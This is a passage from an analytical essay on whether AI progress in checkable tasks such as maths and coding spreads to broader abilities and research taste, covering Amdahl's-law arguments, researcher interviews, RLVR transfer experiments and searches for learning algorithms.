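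Anthropic had answered a similar objection in June. It argued that ideas like the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. Most progress between them comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, which Anthropic says Claude does well. It also argued that AI would speed up research considerably even if it never developed research taste. If choosing directions takes, say, 5 per cent of a researcher's time and Claude does everything else, she can direct 20 times as much work, given enough compute and enough worthwhile directions.

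This is a good reason to expect faster AI R&D, but a weaker reason to expect broader models, because developers fix the failures they notice, and they most easily notice the ones their tests measure.

Anthropic also suggests that AI systems may acquire research taste as they acquired other abilities they once lacked, such as explaining jokes, reasoning about other people's beliefs and solving linguistic riddles. But taste may be harder to learn than explaining jokes. Jokes are plentiful online, and most readers can judge an explanation of one within seconds, whereas few researchers write down why they dropped an experiment, and it may take months to find out whether they were right.

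Anthropic's test of judgement gives mixed support. When the researcher had taken a wrong turn, its best model's suggestions were better than the researcher's choices 64 per cent of the time. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 per cent of the time. An AI that took over every decision would probably correct many mistakes but also discard many good choices.

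In another project, Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. A narrow gain would look much like this, although one project can't show how typical it is.

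Anthropic accepts that more compute and data might never produce a great researcher's judgement, in which case progress would need a new idea, such as a replacement for the Transformer. It considers this unlikely, because every ability it can measure has so far followed the same upward curve. Ord's doubts, however, are mostly about abilities that nobody can measure well.

### The hardest activities set the pace

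If 5 per cent of the work stays at human speed, the whole can't go more than 20 times faster, however good AI becomes at the rest. This is an instance of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science. When a share *p* of the work becomes *k* times faster, the speed-up of the whole is

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*).

If 90 per cent of the work goes 20 times faster and the rest stays at the same speed, the whole goes only 6.9 times faster. Anthropic has already had this problem. Human code review became a bottleneck there once Claude was writing so much of the code.

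Steve Newman, who later helped to organise the July 2025 workshop, applied the law to the *AI 2027* scenario in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (April 2025). The scenario's forecasters estimated that AI R&D would go 5 times faster with a superhuman coder, 25 times faster with a superhuman AI researcher and 2,000 times faster with superintelligence. Newman argued that AI R&D consists of many activities, including data collection and the design of evaluations, and that some will be much harder to automate than others. If AI is no better than people at ten out of 200 activities, and those ten make up 1 per cent of the work, the overall speed-up can't exceed 100 times. He concluded that the largest speed-ups would require AI to be good at nearly all of the activities.

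The forecasters had already answered this objection by arguing that progress depends on which experiments a company runs as well as on how fast it runs them, so an AI with excellent taste could more than double the pace even if coding took as long as before. Newman replied that choosing experiments is an advanced skill that AI will probably acquire well after it learns to run them.

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected that Newman had misread the milestones, because a superhuman AI researcher by definition outperforms the best people at every activity that would otherwise hold research back. Another comment pointed out that AI systems that merely matched people at the ten hardest activities could still do them 30 times faster, which would raise the limit in Newman's example from 100 to 3,000.

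In *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, Newman withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each milestone, and thought he might instead need to allow more time for reaching the milestones. Greenblatt expects a superhuman AI researcher to match or beat the best human experts at almost everything except image processing and physical tasks. If so, someone who forecasts its arrival has already assumed most of the spillover. Newman still wanted to know how fast AI was progressing on messy tasks without easily checked results, and what a full list of AI R&D activities would include.

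Lifland, who also worked on the *AI 2027* forecast, gave two reasons to expect broad progress anyway. An AI that outperforms people on long projects in varied situations has to be good at planning and acting, and those skills should carry over to other fields. And once it learns more efficiently than people, it can quickly pick up the knowledge a new field requires. He acknowledged that the forecasters hadn't justified this step thoroughly, because they hadn't got around to it. The second reason also assumes a gain in learning efficiency, which is part of what believers in spillover have to show.

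Lifland also questioned the line between checkable and uncheckable work. A coding task that takes a few hours has clear tests, but one that takes months may have few reliable checks along the way, and its goals are often vague. To automate the longer task, developers would have to solve much the same training problem that other work without clear checks poses. Lifland therefore expects other skills to follow coding fairly soon. This would make full coding automation good evidence of broad capability, but it also suggests that success on short coding tasks is weak evidence of how close full automation is.

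### Faster research without taste

Daniel Paleka argues in *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* that AI can speed up research without having taste. He agrees that nobody really knows how to train taste. But researchers spend much of their time turning instructions into code, running experiments, looking for bugs and spotting odd results. Developers can easily collect examples of this work or reward it automatically, and an AI that does it shortens the wait between an idea and its result. Paleka concludes that tests of whether AI can do research alone are a poor guide to how quickly an AI company is accelerating.

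Suppose a researcher thinks for two days and then needs ten days to code and run an experiment. If AI cuts the ten days to one, each cycle takes three days instead of twelve, and she learns from four times as many experiments in the same time. Newman's limit still applies, because the two days of thinking keep her from going more than six times faster unless she also thinks faster.

Paleka's argument weakens the case that poor research taste in AI would mean slow progress. It also suggests that gains on checkable tasks could spread through discovery even if AI has no taste, because people could choose to look for better learning methods and AI could test their ideas quickly. But, as Ord has pointed out, a researcher who hands over a four-hour task may miss what she would have learned by doing it.

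### Tacit knowledge and frozen weights

AI systems could develop their own taste only by learning from the experiments they ran, and Lee doubts that today's agents can do this well. When he pasted five paragraphs of his unpublished essay about a maple syrup theft into ChatGPT, the chatbot could not confidently identify the author. After four more paragraphs it named him, but it couldn't point to any specific clue. Language models evidently have tacit knowledge, meaning skill that they can't explain. They acquire it during training, so they can recognise only authors whose work was common in their training data.

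Human scientists keep adding to their tacit knowledge as they watch experiments. An agent with frozen weights can retain what it learns only in its context and notes, and Lee thinks that fixing this may require rethinking the Transformer. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had praised agents because each one "is just its files", so its owner can replace the language model and keep the memories. Lee sees this as the weakness, since files hold little tacit knowledge.

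Notes and long contexts are partial substitutes. An agent's notes can include the raw results of failed experiments for a later model to study. A long context lets a model pick up a pattern from many examples without putting it into words, but developers stay well below the maximum length because of cost and declining performance.

Retraining seems more promising, because it puts experience into the weights. Paleka suggests that AI companies could record what their researchers type and train models to imitate it. They could also train on their agents' experiments. A hunch based on experiments run in March might then appear in a model released in June. A person watching the experiments would have had the hunch much sooner, but the model could learn from thousands of agents at once. A model that imitates researchers will also copy their mistakes, unless the company can tell which decisions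 turned out well.

### Taste that goes out of date

Oliver Sourbut, who has written about the role of experiments in AI, treats research taste as a stock that researchers build up by observing experiments and lose as they forget or as the field moves on. General habits such as open-mindedness carry over between fields, but knowing which experiment will be informative mostly comes from experience in that field. On this view, taste gained from speeding up small training runs would have limited use in biology and might lose its value within AI research too.

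A simple equation, which is not Sourbut's own, shows how this connects taste with learning efficiency. Let *T* be the stock of taste, *x* the number of experiments observed each month, *e* the taste gained from each one, and *d* the share of taste that goes out of date each month. Then

next *T* = (1 − *d*)*T* + *ex*,

and taste settles at *ex*/*d*. With 100 experiments a month, *e* = 0.1 and *d* = 0.1, it settles at 100. Doubling learning efficiency, *e*, doubles taste, and so does doubling the number of experiments.

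Sourbut thinks that new insights are roughly the product of taste and the number of experiments. In the example, doubling the experiments would then eventually produce four times the insights, because each experiment would also be better chosen. But if the field moved twice as fast as a result, taste would go out of date twice as fast and stay at 100, and the insights would only double. An agent with frozen weights has an *e* close to zero between training runs, apart from its notes and context, so it could run a million experiments and gain very little taste.

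Thinking harder about each experiment is a poor substitute. Suppose an agent generates proposals whose quality follows a bell curve, and picks the best. On average, the best of 10 is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2, so each tenfold increase in effort adds less than the last. The agent also has to recognise the best proposal, which already requires taste. An agent that refined its earlier proposals could do better.

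Lifland's intuition is that taste is relatively general, although he agrees that expertise helps. If he is right, taste developed in AI research would carry over to other fields and probably lose its value more slowly. AI systems could also pool experience across many copies, whereas human researchers can share theirs only through conversation and writing. Neither Sourbut nor Lifland offers measurements. Their disagreement matters a lot for forecasts that represent taste as a single number.

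### How researchers divide

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and five came from other companies or nonprofits.

| View expressed in the interview | Interviews (of 25) |
|---|---|
| AI will progress from coding help to autonomous research | 17 |
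| Technical limits are a reason to doubt explosive growth | 16 |
| Having research ideas is a different ability from carrying them out | 15 |
| Compute could be a limit | 11 |
| Data could be a limit | 5 |
| AI systems could not achieve recursive self-improvement | 2 |

At least eight people must have expressed both of the first two views, expecting automated research but doubting an explosion. Both optimists and sceptics separated ideas from execution, and they often expected ideas to be harder. Two participants thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones. A doctoral student argued that the most valuable ideas are rare, while machine learning models tend to learn what is typical. By contrast, a researcher at a leading AI company thought a model that was really good at coding would already be close to very good at AI research.

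Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automation, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Some company researchers said they were more optimistic because they had seen first-hand how earlier objections failed. More sceptical participants noted that AI companies need to impress investors, and that people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies.

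The counts don't represent the wider research community. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only 14 per cent agreed to take part. They found many of the invitees through papers and workshops on self-improving AI, and others through personal contacts and recommendations. One author identified the themes alone, so no second reader checked the counts. The counts also depend on what came up in conversation, so someone who never mentioned data may still have thought it was a limit.

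Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, half expected AI companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected public release. The paper's abstract gives a different figure, 17 of 25, for those who expected such systems to be increasingly reserved for companies or governments. Companies that kept their best models to themselves would lose some of the outside experience that Reed thinks broad capability requires.

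Toner and colleagues report, without giving counts, that participants in the July 2025 workshop who had strong views mostly expected either rapid progress to very advanced AI or slower progress that levels off early. Some of the disagreement came from different pictures of automation. In one, AI takes over a growing share of the work until no bottleneck is left. In another, Amdahl's law holds and people remain in charge of whatever AI can't do. In a third, called the "expanding pie", research keeps requiring new kinds of human contribution as AI takes over the old ones, so progress might be very fast without making people unnecessary. Newman and Greenblatt both co-wrote the report, which suggests that the disagreement persists after close discussion.

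Toner and colleagues warn that new evidence may not settle the dispute. When AI models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, people who expected slow progress could see a sign of limited general intelligence, while those who expected fast progress could blame poor software tools. Likewise, a rise in the share of automated tasks might mean that the rest will follow, or only that the easily checked tasks came first. To look for spillover, they suggest tracking whether learning efficiency improves as AI R&D becomes more automated, and how much training in simulation helps with real work.

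## Training experiments on whether gains in maths and code reach other tasks

Several groups have tested transfer by using RLVR to train models, mostly small open-weight ones, on one kind of task and measuring the change on others. Their main results disagree, and much of the disagreement probably comes from what the models could already do beforehand.

### Nearby and distant subjects

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 open models trained by reinforcement learning with the same models before that training. The models had between 1.5 billion and 32 billion parameters, or weights. Developers had trained most of them on maths, code or both, and the rest on finance, chat or following instructions. The 16 benchmarks covered maths, programming and "knowledge-intensive reasoning", which meant fact-checking and questions about medicine, law and finance.

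On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 percentage points in the subjects a model had trained on and fell by 3.19 points elsewhere. Results varied widely between models. Eight of the 18 models got worse even in their own subject, so they had no gain to transfer, and six improved outside it. The 7-billion-parameter version of one coding model, Absolute Zero Reasoner, gained 30 points on code and lost 23 on everything else, while the 14-billion-parameter version gained about 25 points on code and 24 elsewhere.

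Models trained only on maths gained 4.77 points on code, and models trained only on code gained 15.44 points on maths. But models trained on maths, code or both lost an average of 0.27 points on knowledge-intensive questions. Hu and colleagues think gains carry over when two subjects need similar reasoning. A proof and a program both consist of exact steps, whereas a legal question may depend on how to read an ambiguous document.

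The developers of these models had used different data, algorithms and settings, any of which could have affected the scores. Hu and colleagues therefore trained three copies of one 1.5-billion-parameter model, using the same settings and 40,000 problems for each. They trained one copy on maths, one on code and one on questions from other subjects. None improved significantly on the other two subjects taken together. The maths copy gained 3.13 points on maths and lost 1.81 outside it. It improved on code but lost more on the knowledge-intensive questions. The gap between its gains inside and outside maths widened as training went on.

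Some of the distant tests measured ability poorly. PubMedQA consists of medical questions to be answered yes, no or maybe. One open model's score on it fell from 3.26 to 1.28 per cent after training on finance, though guessing would give about 33 per cent. Both before and after training, the model was probably failing to answer in a form the grader accepted, so the drop is weak evidence about medical reasoning.

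Hu and colleagues also repeated the maths training on a different model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. It gained 6.47 points on maths and 1.41 points on other tasks, and both gains were statistically significant. They count this as another failure to generalise because the gap between the two gains was again about 5 points. For a forecast, though, a small gain on other tasks is quite different from a loss.

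### A model's own attempts and a teacher's answers

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 20 open models that were good at maths and found that most did not carry their gains over to other fields. The training method was the best predictor of transfer. Gains transferred better in models trained by reinforcement learning than in those trained by *supervised fine-tuning*, which makes a model more likely to reproduce example answers token by token.

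To compare the methods fairly, the researchers started with Qwen3-14B-Base, a *base model*, which has learned to predict text but has had little or no training as an assistant. They trained one copy with reinforcement learning on about 47,000 maths problems, rewarding it whenever its final answer was correct. They trained another to imitate a larger model's correct solutions to the same problems. Average maths scores rose from 27.7 to 53.8 with reinforcement learning and to 49.8 with imitation. On four tests that need little reasoning, such as following instructions, the average rose from 45.7 to 53.2 with reinforcement learning but fell to 21.1 with imitation. Programming scores rose from 29.7 to 40.6 with reinforcement learning and fell to 21.9 with imitation.

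Huan and colleagues summarise such results in a *transferability index*. For each benchmark, they divide the change in score by the original score. They then average these relative gains within each group of benchmarks and calculate

index = 100 × (average relative gain on the other tasks) / (average relative gain on maths).

The scores of the copy trained by reinforcement learning give the following:

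| Benchmark | Before | After | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 328.5% |
| AIME 2025 (maths) | 9.3 | 38.0 | 308.6% |
| MATH500 (maths) | 60.4 | 87.8 | 45.4% |
| OlympiadBench (maths) | 27.9 | 33.8 | 21.1% |
| **Average, maths** | | | **175.9%** |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 182.0% |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 74.0 | 9.3% |
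| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 1.2% |
| HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 35.7 | 40.7 | 14.0% |
| **Average, non-reasoning** | | | **51.6%** |

The index is 100 × 51.6 / 175.9, or 29.3. Most of it comes from CoQA, where the base model's score was so low that an 18-point rise nearly tripled it. Without CoQA the index would be 4.6, so using 0.293 as the spillover in a forecasting model would be a mistake.

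The two copies differed in whose text they learned from. *On-policy* training, such as RLVR, uses text the model has just written itself. *Off-policy* training uses text from another source, in this case the larger model. Suppose the larger model often writes "Wait" where the smaller one would do so with a probability of only 0.001. Each time the word appears in an example, imitation pushes its probability up almost as hard as it can. In on-policy training, the word would appear in about one attempt in 1,000, and the software would reinforce it only if that attempt did better than average. On-policy training mostly changes how often a model produces things it already writes, so it changes less of the model's behaviour on other tasks.

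Huan and colleagues found signs of this disturbance when they asked the models for a resignation email. They counted the tokens that training had moved up or down in the model's ranking of possible next tokens. The copy trained by reinforcement learning had 14 and the copy trained by imitation had 158. Many of the 158 were words like "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively", which are useful in a long calculation but not in a resignation email.

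This comparison alone can't separate the effect of on-policy text from the effect of a reward. The 2026 conference version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* adds experiments that separate the two, and identifies on-policy training as the main cause of transfer, whether the signal comes from reinforcement learning or supervised learning. Part of the advantage, however, is that on-policy training does less damage to existing skills. Preserving those skills is useful to a developer, but it doesn't count as spillover because the skills haven't improved.

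### Changing the tasks and the reward separately

RLVR differs from the usual training for conversation in its prompts and in its reward, which comes from an automatic check instead of a reward model. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied these one at a time in *Where and What to Reward?*. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, each on 5,000 prompts with the same algorithm. The prompts were competition maths problems, web questions with known answers (mostly in science and engineering), or open-ended chat requests. The reward came either from a check against the correct answer or from a reward model that was not given it.

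They scored conversation with two benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, in which another language model compares each answer with one from an older GPT-4 model. AlpacaEval adjusts for the length of the answers, and Arena-Hard uses more demanding requests.

| Prompts and reward | MATH500 | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
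| Maths, automatic check | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Web questions, automatic check | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Maths, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions, reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The maths and code scores hardly depend on which prompts or reward are used in training. Training on chat requests with a reward model raised MATH500 by 7.6 points, although only 4.4 per cent of the requests concerned mathematics. RLVR on maths prompts raised it by 8.2 points. The automatic check used in RLVR helped a little more on the hardest competition problems. Both sets of prompts produced the same gain in programming, although 24 per cent of the chat requests were about technology and computing and the maths prompts contained almost no programming.

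The chat training probably brought out abilities the model already had, since just 1,000 prompts were enough to raise its MATH500 score to 76.4. The few hundred maths questions among the chat requests seem unlikely to have taught it much mathematics. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) similarly found that RLVR-trained models remained within the limits of what their base models could do. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that RLVR improved arithmetic by changing the probabilities of the model's outputs, while its internal representations of reasoning errors stayed much the same.

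If this is right, RLVR on maths can improve performance on a task unlike maths only when the model already has a useful habit but uses it too rarely. The evidence from Yin and colleagues is mixed. They gave each model 32 attempts at each of 90 competition problems. The base model solved 33.3 per cent at least once and the model trained on maths solved 38.9 per cent, so the training may have slightly widened the range of problems it can solve. On the 30 problems from 2026, however, the base model solved 36.7 per cent and the trained model 30.0 per cent, a difference of only two problems.

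Conversation scores depended on both the prompts and the reward. With automatic checks, the AlpacaEval score never went above 35.1. More data of the same kind didn't help either, as General-Reasoner, an existing model trained on 230,000 questions with checkable answers, scored 30.3. The reward model raised the score much further, but mainly when the prompts were open-ended. Training on conversation improved maths and code almost as much as training on maths did, but training on maths helped conversation much less than training on it directly.

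Even so, maths training alone raised AlpacaEval from 4.3 to 29.9, though much of this gain probably came from learning to give a complete answer and then stop. On Arena-Hard, 25.6 per cent of the base model's responses ran on until they hit the length limit, and maths training cut this to 3.2 per cent. Yin and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, whose developers had already taught it to follow instructions. RLVR on maths raised its AlpacaEval score only from 20.8 to 23.3 and its Arena-Hard score from 26.0 to 27.2. Training on chat prompts with a reward model raised them to 35.1 and 45.9.

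The Llama result is a better guide to frontier models, which learned to act as assistants long ago. It also helps explain why Huan and colleagues found more transfer than Hu and colleagues. Huan and colleagues' controlled experiment with Qwen3-14B started from a base model that still had to learn simple things about answering questions, whereas Hu and colleagues chose models whose starting versions could already follow basic instructions.

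The choice of tests accounts for some of the asymmetry. The reward model and the judge both estimate which answer people would prefer, so training with the reward model also raises the judge's scores. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge, the chat-trained model's lead on AlpacaEval over the model trained by RLVR on maths shrank from 31 points to 13. But the order stayed the same, and length and formatting explained little of the lead on Arena-Hard. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) also found that open models trained by RLVR on maths were worse at chat than ordinary instruction-tuned models.

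Developers can combine the two kinds of training. A model trained first on maths with an automatic check and then on chat with a reward model scored 83.2 on MATH500 and 80.3 on Arena-Hard, both higher than either stage achieved alone. When the order was reversed, the maths stage lowered the AlpacaEval score from 61.2 to 52.2. Adding more checkable tasks at the end of training could therefore weaken a model's open-ended skills even as its benchmark scores rose.

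### Passing one model's reasoning to another

A reward model could improve answers without improving the thinking behind them. Most recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can study the two separately. Good reasoning should help any model that receives it, so in *RLVR Training of LLMs Does Not Improve Thinking Ability for General QA*, Li, Pang and Yu (2026) gave one model's reasoning about a question to a second model and had the second model write only the answer.

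They first tried this with three sizes of Qwen3. On maths problems, the 1.7-billion-parameter model got 67 per cent right when it used its own reasoning and 82.5 per cent when it used reasoning from the 8-billion-parameter model. Letting the larger model write the answer as well added 1 more point. On AlpacaEval's general questions, the larger model's reasoning raised the small model's win rate from 46.0 to 56.6 per cent, and letting the larger model write the answer too raised it to 67.7 per cent.

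Li and colleagues report nearly equal gains from the better reasoning (10.6 points) and the better answers (11.1 points), yet they conclude that reasoning matters much less for general questions. The experiment also compares large models with small ones, rather than a model before and after RLVR, so it can't establish the claim in the paper's title.

Their second experiment does compare models before and after training, but the training used a reward model on general questions. The smallest Qwen3 model's average reward on ExpertQA, a set of questions written by experts, rose from 0.1842 to 0.2182. Li and colleagues then paired each version's reasoning with the other version's answer. When the old model answered using the new model's reasoning, the average reward was 0.1849, almost no improvement. When the new model answered using the old model's reasoning, the average rose to 0.2148, achieving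 90 per cent of the full gain. Training had taught the model to write answers that scored better, but had hardly made its reasoning more useful.

The other models they tried gave less extreme results. For a small model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its larger reasoning model, the new reasoning alone produced 45 per cent of the gain. Training the smallest Qwen3 model on maths raised its accuracy by 9.2 points. New reasoning alone raised it by 7.6 points and new answers alone by 7.45, so even in maths the improvement did not come only from the reasoning.

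Training research taste with a reward model could run into the same problem, producing better-written proposals without better choices of experiment. Li and colleagues propose training only the reasoning at first, without changing how the model writes its answers. They report that this improves both, though their reward still comes from a model's rating of the answer.

### A coding agent on longer and harder tasks

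Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained a much larger model, Kimi K2.7 Code, which has a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token. All three work at the data company Surge AI, and they trained the model on 1,700 tasks that experts had written for the company. In 1,000 of these, the model had to change an existing codebase in a specified way, and in the other 700 it had to produce a particular result using a command line.

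The reward was the fraction of hidden checks that the agent's work passed, so passing 3 of 12 scored 0.25. If the agent broke anything in the codebase that had worked before, it scored zero, even if it passed all 12. Partial credit makes hard tasks more useful for training. If attempts were marked only pass or fail and 10 per cent passed, all eight attempts in a group would get the same result 43 per cent of the time, and the model would learn nothing from those groups.

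| Benchmark | Tasks | Before | After | 95% interval for the gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 60.1% | 64.8% | −0.2 to 9.7 |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 31.0% | 43.4% | −0.2 to 24.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 67.4% | 82.0% | 1.8 to 26.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | 1.4% | 12.1% | 2.5 to 20.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | 0.0% | 7.6% | 0.6 to 16.5 |
| SWE-Marathon | 20 | 5.0% | 25.0% | −3.2 to 42.3 |

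The model's score rose on all six outside benchmarks, by 4.7 to 20.0 percentage points. Three of the intervals include zero, but the combined improvement is very unlikely to be luck (*p* < 0.001). The largest gain, which is also the least certain, was on SWE-Marathon, where the model went from completing 1 of the 20 tasks to completing 5. Those tasks involve building complete software systems, which takes an agent hours and was unlike anything in the training. Four of the benchmarks came out after Surge AI had collected the training tasks, so the training tasks can't have been copied from them.

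Mehta and colleagues think the agent learned to finish its work properly. Before training, its median failed attempt on DeepSWE passed 86 per cent of the tests for the requested feature. In one case it met nearly all of the 20 requirements but put two functions in the wrong place, and 16 of 137 tests failed. After training, it put them where the instructions said. On another task it had to write a program that unpacks compressed files, but it had no such files to test with. The trained agent first wrote a compressor to make some.

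These examples come from tasks that the agent failed before training and solved afterwards, so they were bound to show improvement. The experiment also lacked a second copy of the model trained on ordinary coding tasks, so it is unclear whether the experts' tasks and the unusual reward mattered or whether any similar amount of practice would have done as well.

These results show transfer within coding. The tests were harder and longer than the training tasks, two of them used different software to connect the model to its tools, and some of the problems came from science or hardware design. But the agent always received a written specification, solved the problem by writing and running programs, and had to pass a hidden automatic check at the end. In AI R&D, such training should help with implementing an experiment and keeping it running, but these tests don't measure whether it helps with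 deciding what to try.

### Distance, reward and model size

The results fit together better when we arrange them by the distance between the training and the test.

| Training and test | Change, in points | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks to longer or harder coding tasks | +4.7 to +20.0 | Mehta and colleagues |
| Code to maths | +15.4 | Hu and colleagues |
| Maths to code | +4.8 | Hu and colleagues |
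| Maths to conversation, starting from a base model | +25.6 | Yin and colleagues |
| Maths to conversation, starting from an instruction-tuned model | +2.5 | Yin and colleagues |
| Maths and code to medicine, law, finance and fact-checking | −0.3 | Hu and colleagues |

Points on different benchmarks aren't equivalent, so the table gives only a rough ordering. Gains are largest on tasks of the same kind as the training tasks and close to zero on the most distant subjects. The exception is conversation when training starts from a base model, where most of the gain probably comes from the model learning to answer at all.

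Tasks can also differ from the training tasks in difficulty. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) lists many experiments in which RLVR helped beyond its training tasks, including some where practice at games and puzzles improved general reasoning scores. On the paper's own artificial test problems, however, performance after RLVR collapsed on harder tasks outside the training distribution. The coding agent did improve on harder tasks, perhaps because most of its failures were near misses that better checking could fix.

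The type of reward matters most when the test has no single correct answer. When RLVR checks only the final answer to a maths problem, a clear explanation and a confusing one earn the same reward, so the training doesn't directly favour clarity. A reward model can encourage such qualities, but it may improve only the presentation. Research taste also involves questions with no single correct answer, which is a reason to expect training on checkable tasks to improve it less than training on code improves maths.

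Larger models may transfer more, but the evidence is thin. *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025) trained models on one type of question about cause and effect and tested them on another. RLVR beat supervised fine-tuning in models with at least 7 billion parameters, whereas models with 3 billion couldn't reason through the problems before or after training. This suggests that RLVR works only when the model already has some competence. Yet Hu and colleagues found that gains in the training subject grew more with model size than gains elsewhere, and Yin and colleagues saw the same asymmetry at 8 billion parameters as at 4 billion. Larger models might therefore transfer more to related problems but not much more to distant ones.

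### From small experiments to frontier training

A frontier company trains on many kinds of task at once, with far more compute than these experiments used, and this could change the result. A model that practises only competition maths can do well with habits that are useful only there, such as always looking for a neat numerical answer. If it also practises coding, spreadsheets, customer service and scientific calculations, it has more to gain from habits that work in all of them, such as rereading the instructions or testing an assumption. An earlier experiment mentioned by Mehta and colleagues, who ran it, gives some support for this. Training a model on long office tasks, with no software engineering among them, raised its score on SWE-Bench Pro from 20.5 to 26.3 per cent.

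Small experiments with one subject can't rule this out, and the experiment with Kimi K2.7 Code used a large model but only coding tasks. A better test would keep the total amount of training fixed, vary the number of environments, and exclude one whole field from all of them. Public results for frontier models can't replace such a test, because companies keep adding tasks from law, medicine and research to training.

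The benchmarks in these five studies also don't measure research taste or vision, because they all grade the model's response to a given question or assignment and none requires the model to choose between experiments or research problems. They don't measure learning efficiency either, since nobody counted how many examples the trained models needed to learn something new. The closest thing to taste is the coding agent's habit of building its own checks, which resembles a researcher's habit of looking for a bug before trusting a surprisingly good result. But the agent could check its work against a detailed specification, while a researcher often has to decide what the result should have been. To test directly whether RLVR on code improves taste, researchers could have one model predict which of the same set of proposed experiments would work, before and after the training, and compare its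 accuracy.

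## Whether optimising a fixed score can produce better learning methods

Narrow gains could also spread if a search discovers better learning methods. Even a search with no research taste or vision could find them, provided that its score rises whenever a method makes models learn more efficiently.

### Learning efficiency as a score

Learning efficiency is hard to judge at work but fairly easy to measure in an experiment. Researchers can fix the amount of training text, train a small model from scratch with each proposed method, and compare the models' prediction errors on unseen text. They can also give a system several unfamiliar tasks, let it practise each one a set number of times, and score only its final performance. If a system using method *m* scores *sᵢ*(*m*, *n*) on task *i* after *n* tries, the search looks for the method with the highest average over *K* tasks:

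*J*(*m*) = (1/*K*) Σᵢ *sᵢ*(*m*, *n*).

A computer can calculate *J* without human judgement, so an agent can optimise it as it does training speed. But people choose the tasks and the number of tries, *n*. Suppose one method reaches 60 per cent after 10 tries and never improves further, while another reaches 40 per cent after 10 tries and 95 per cent after 1,000. With *n* = 10, the search would pick the first method.

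Epoch AI already scores language models in roughly this way, using a complex and fairly obscure board game called Earthborne Rangers. The model plays the game repeatedly and is told that only the last two playthroughs count, so it can explore in the earlier ones. Epoch AI takes the better of the last two scores and repeats the procedure five times. It regards learning an obscure game as a reasonable proxy for learning a new job. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that AI struggled to learn from experience on this test. ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, tests a similar ability. An agent could use either benchmark as the target of a search, although a search on a single board game might find a method that is good only for learning that game.

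GPT-3, a language model OpenAI presented in 2020, is a famous case of a broad ability arising from a narrow score. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. When users put a few worked examples in the prompt, such as English words with their French translations, GPT-3 often continued the pattern correctly without any change to its weights. Its training hadn't directly scored it on learning from examples, but ordinary text is full of lists, tables and repeated formats, so a model that learns from the earlier entries predicts the later ones better.

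GPT-3 shows that optimising a fixed score can produce a general way of learning when the training data is varied enough, though the model still lacked continual learning. People chose its network design and decided to make it much larger, so it isn't evidence that an automated search would have found the same model.

### Learning rules found by search

In reinforcement learning, an update rule determines how an agent changes its weights after it has acted and seen the result. People have usually designed these rules by hand. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) used a search to find one in toy environments. The search also found a substitute for the value function, the estimate of future reward that many hand-designed rules use. Agents trained with the new rule also learned to play Atari video games reasonably well, though the search had not used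 those games.

DeepMind later did this on a much larger scale. Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, found a rule called Disco57 using 57 Atari games. The search works like this:

1. A neural network called the meta-network decides how each agent should change its weights. The meta-network's own weights therefore define the learning rule.
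2. Many agents play the games and learn with the current rule.
3. The software measures how well they play and adjusts the meta-network so that agents using it will learn to play better.
4. Fresh agents replace the old ones at intervals, so the rule has to work for beginners as well as for experienced players.
5. At the end, researchers freeze the rule and use it to train new agents, including on games that played no part in the search.

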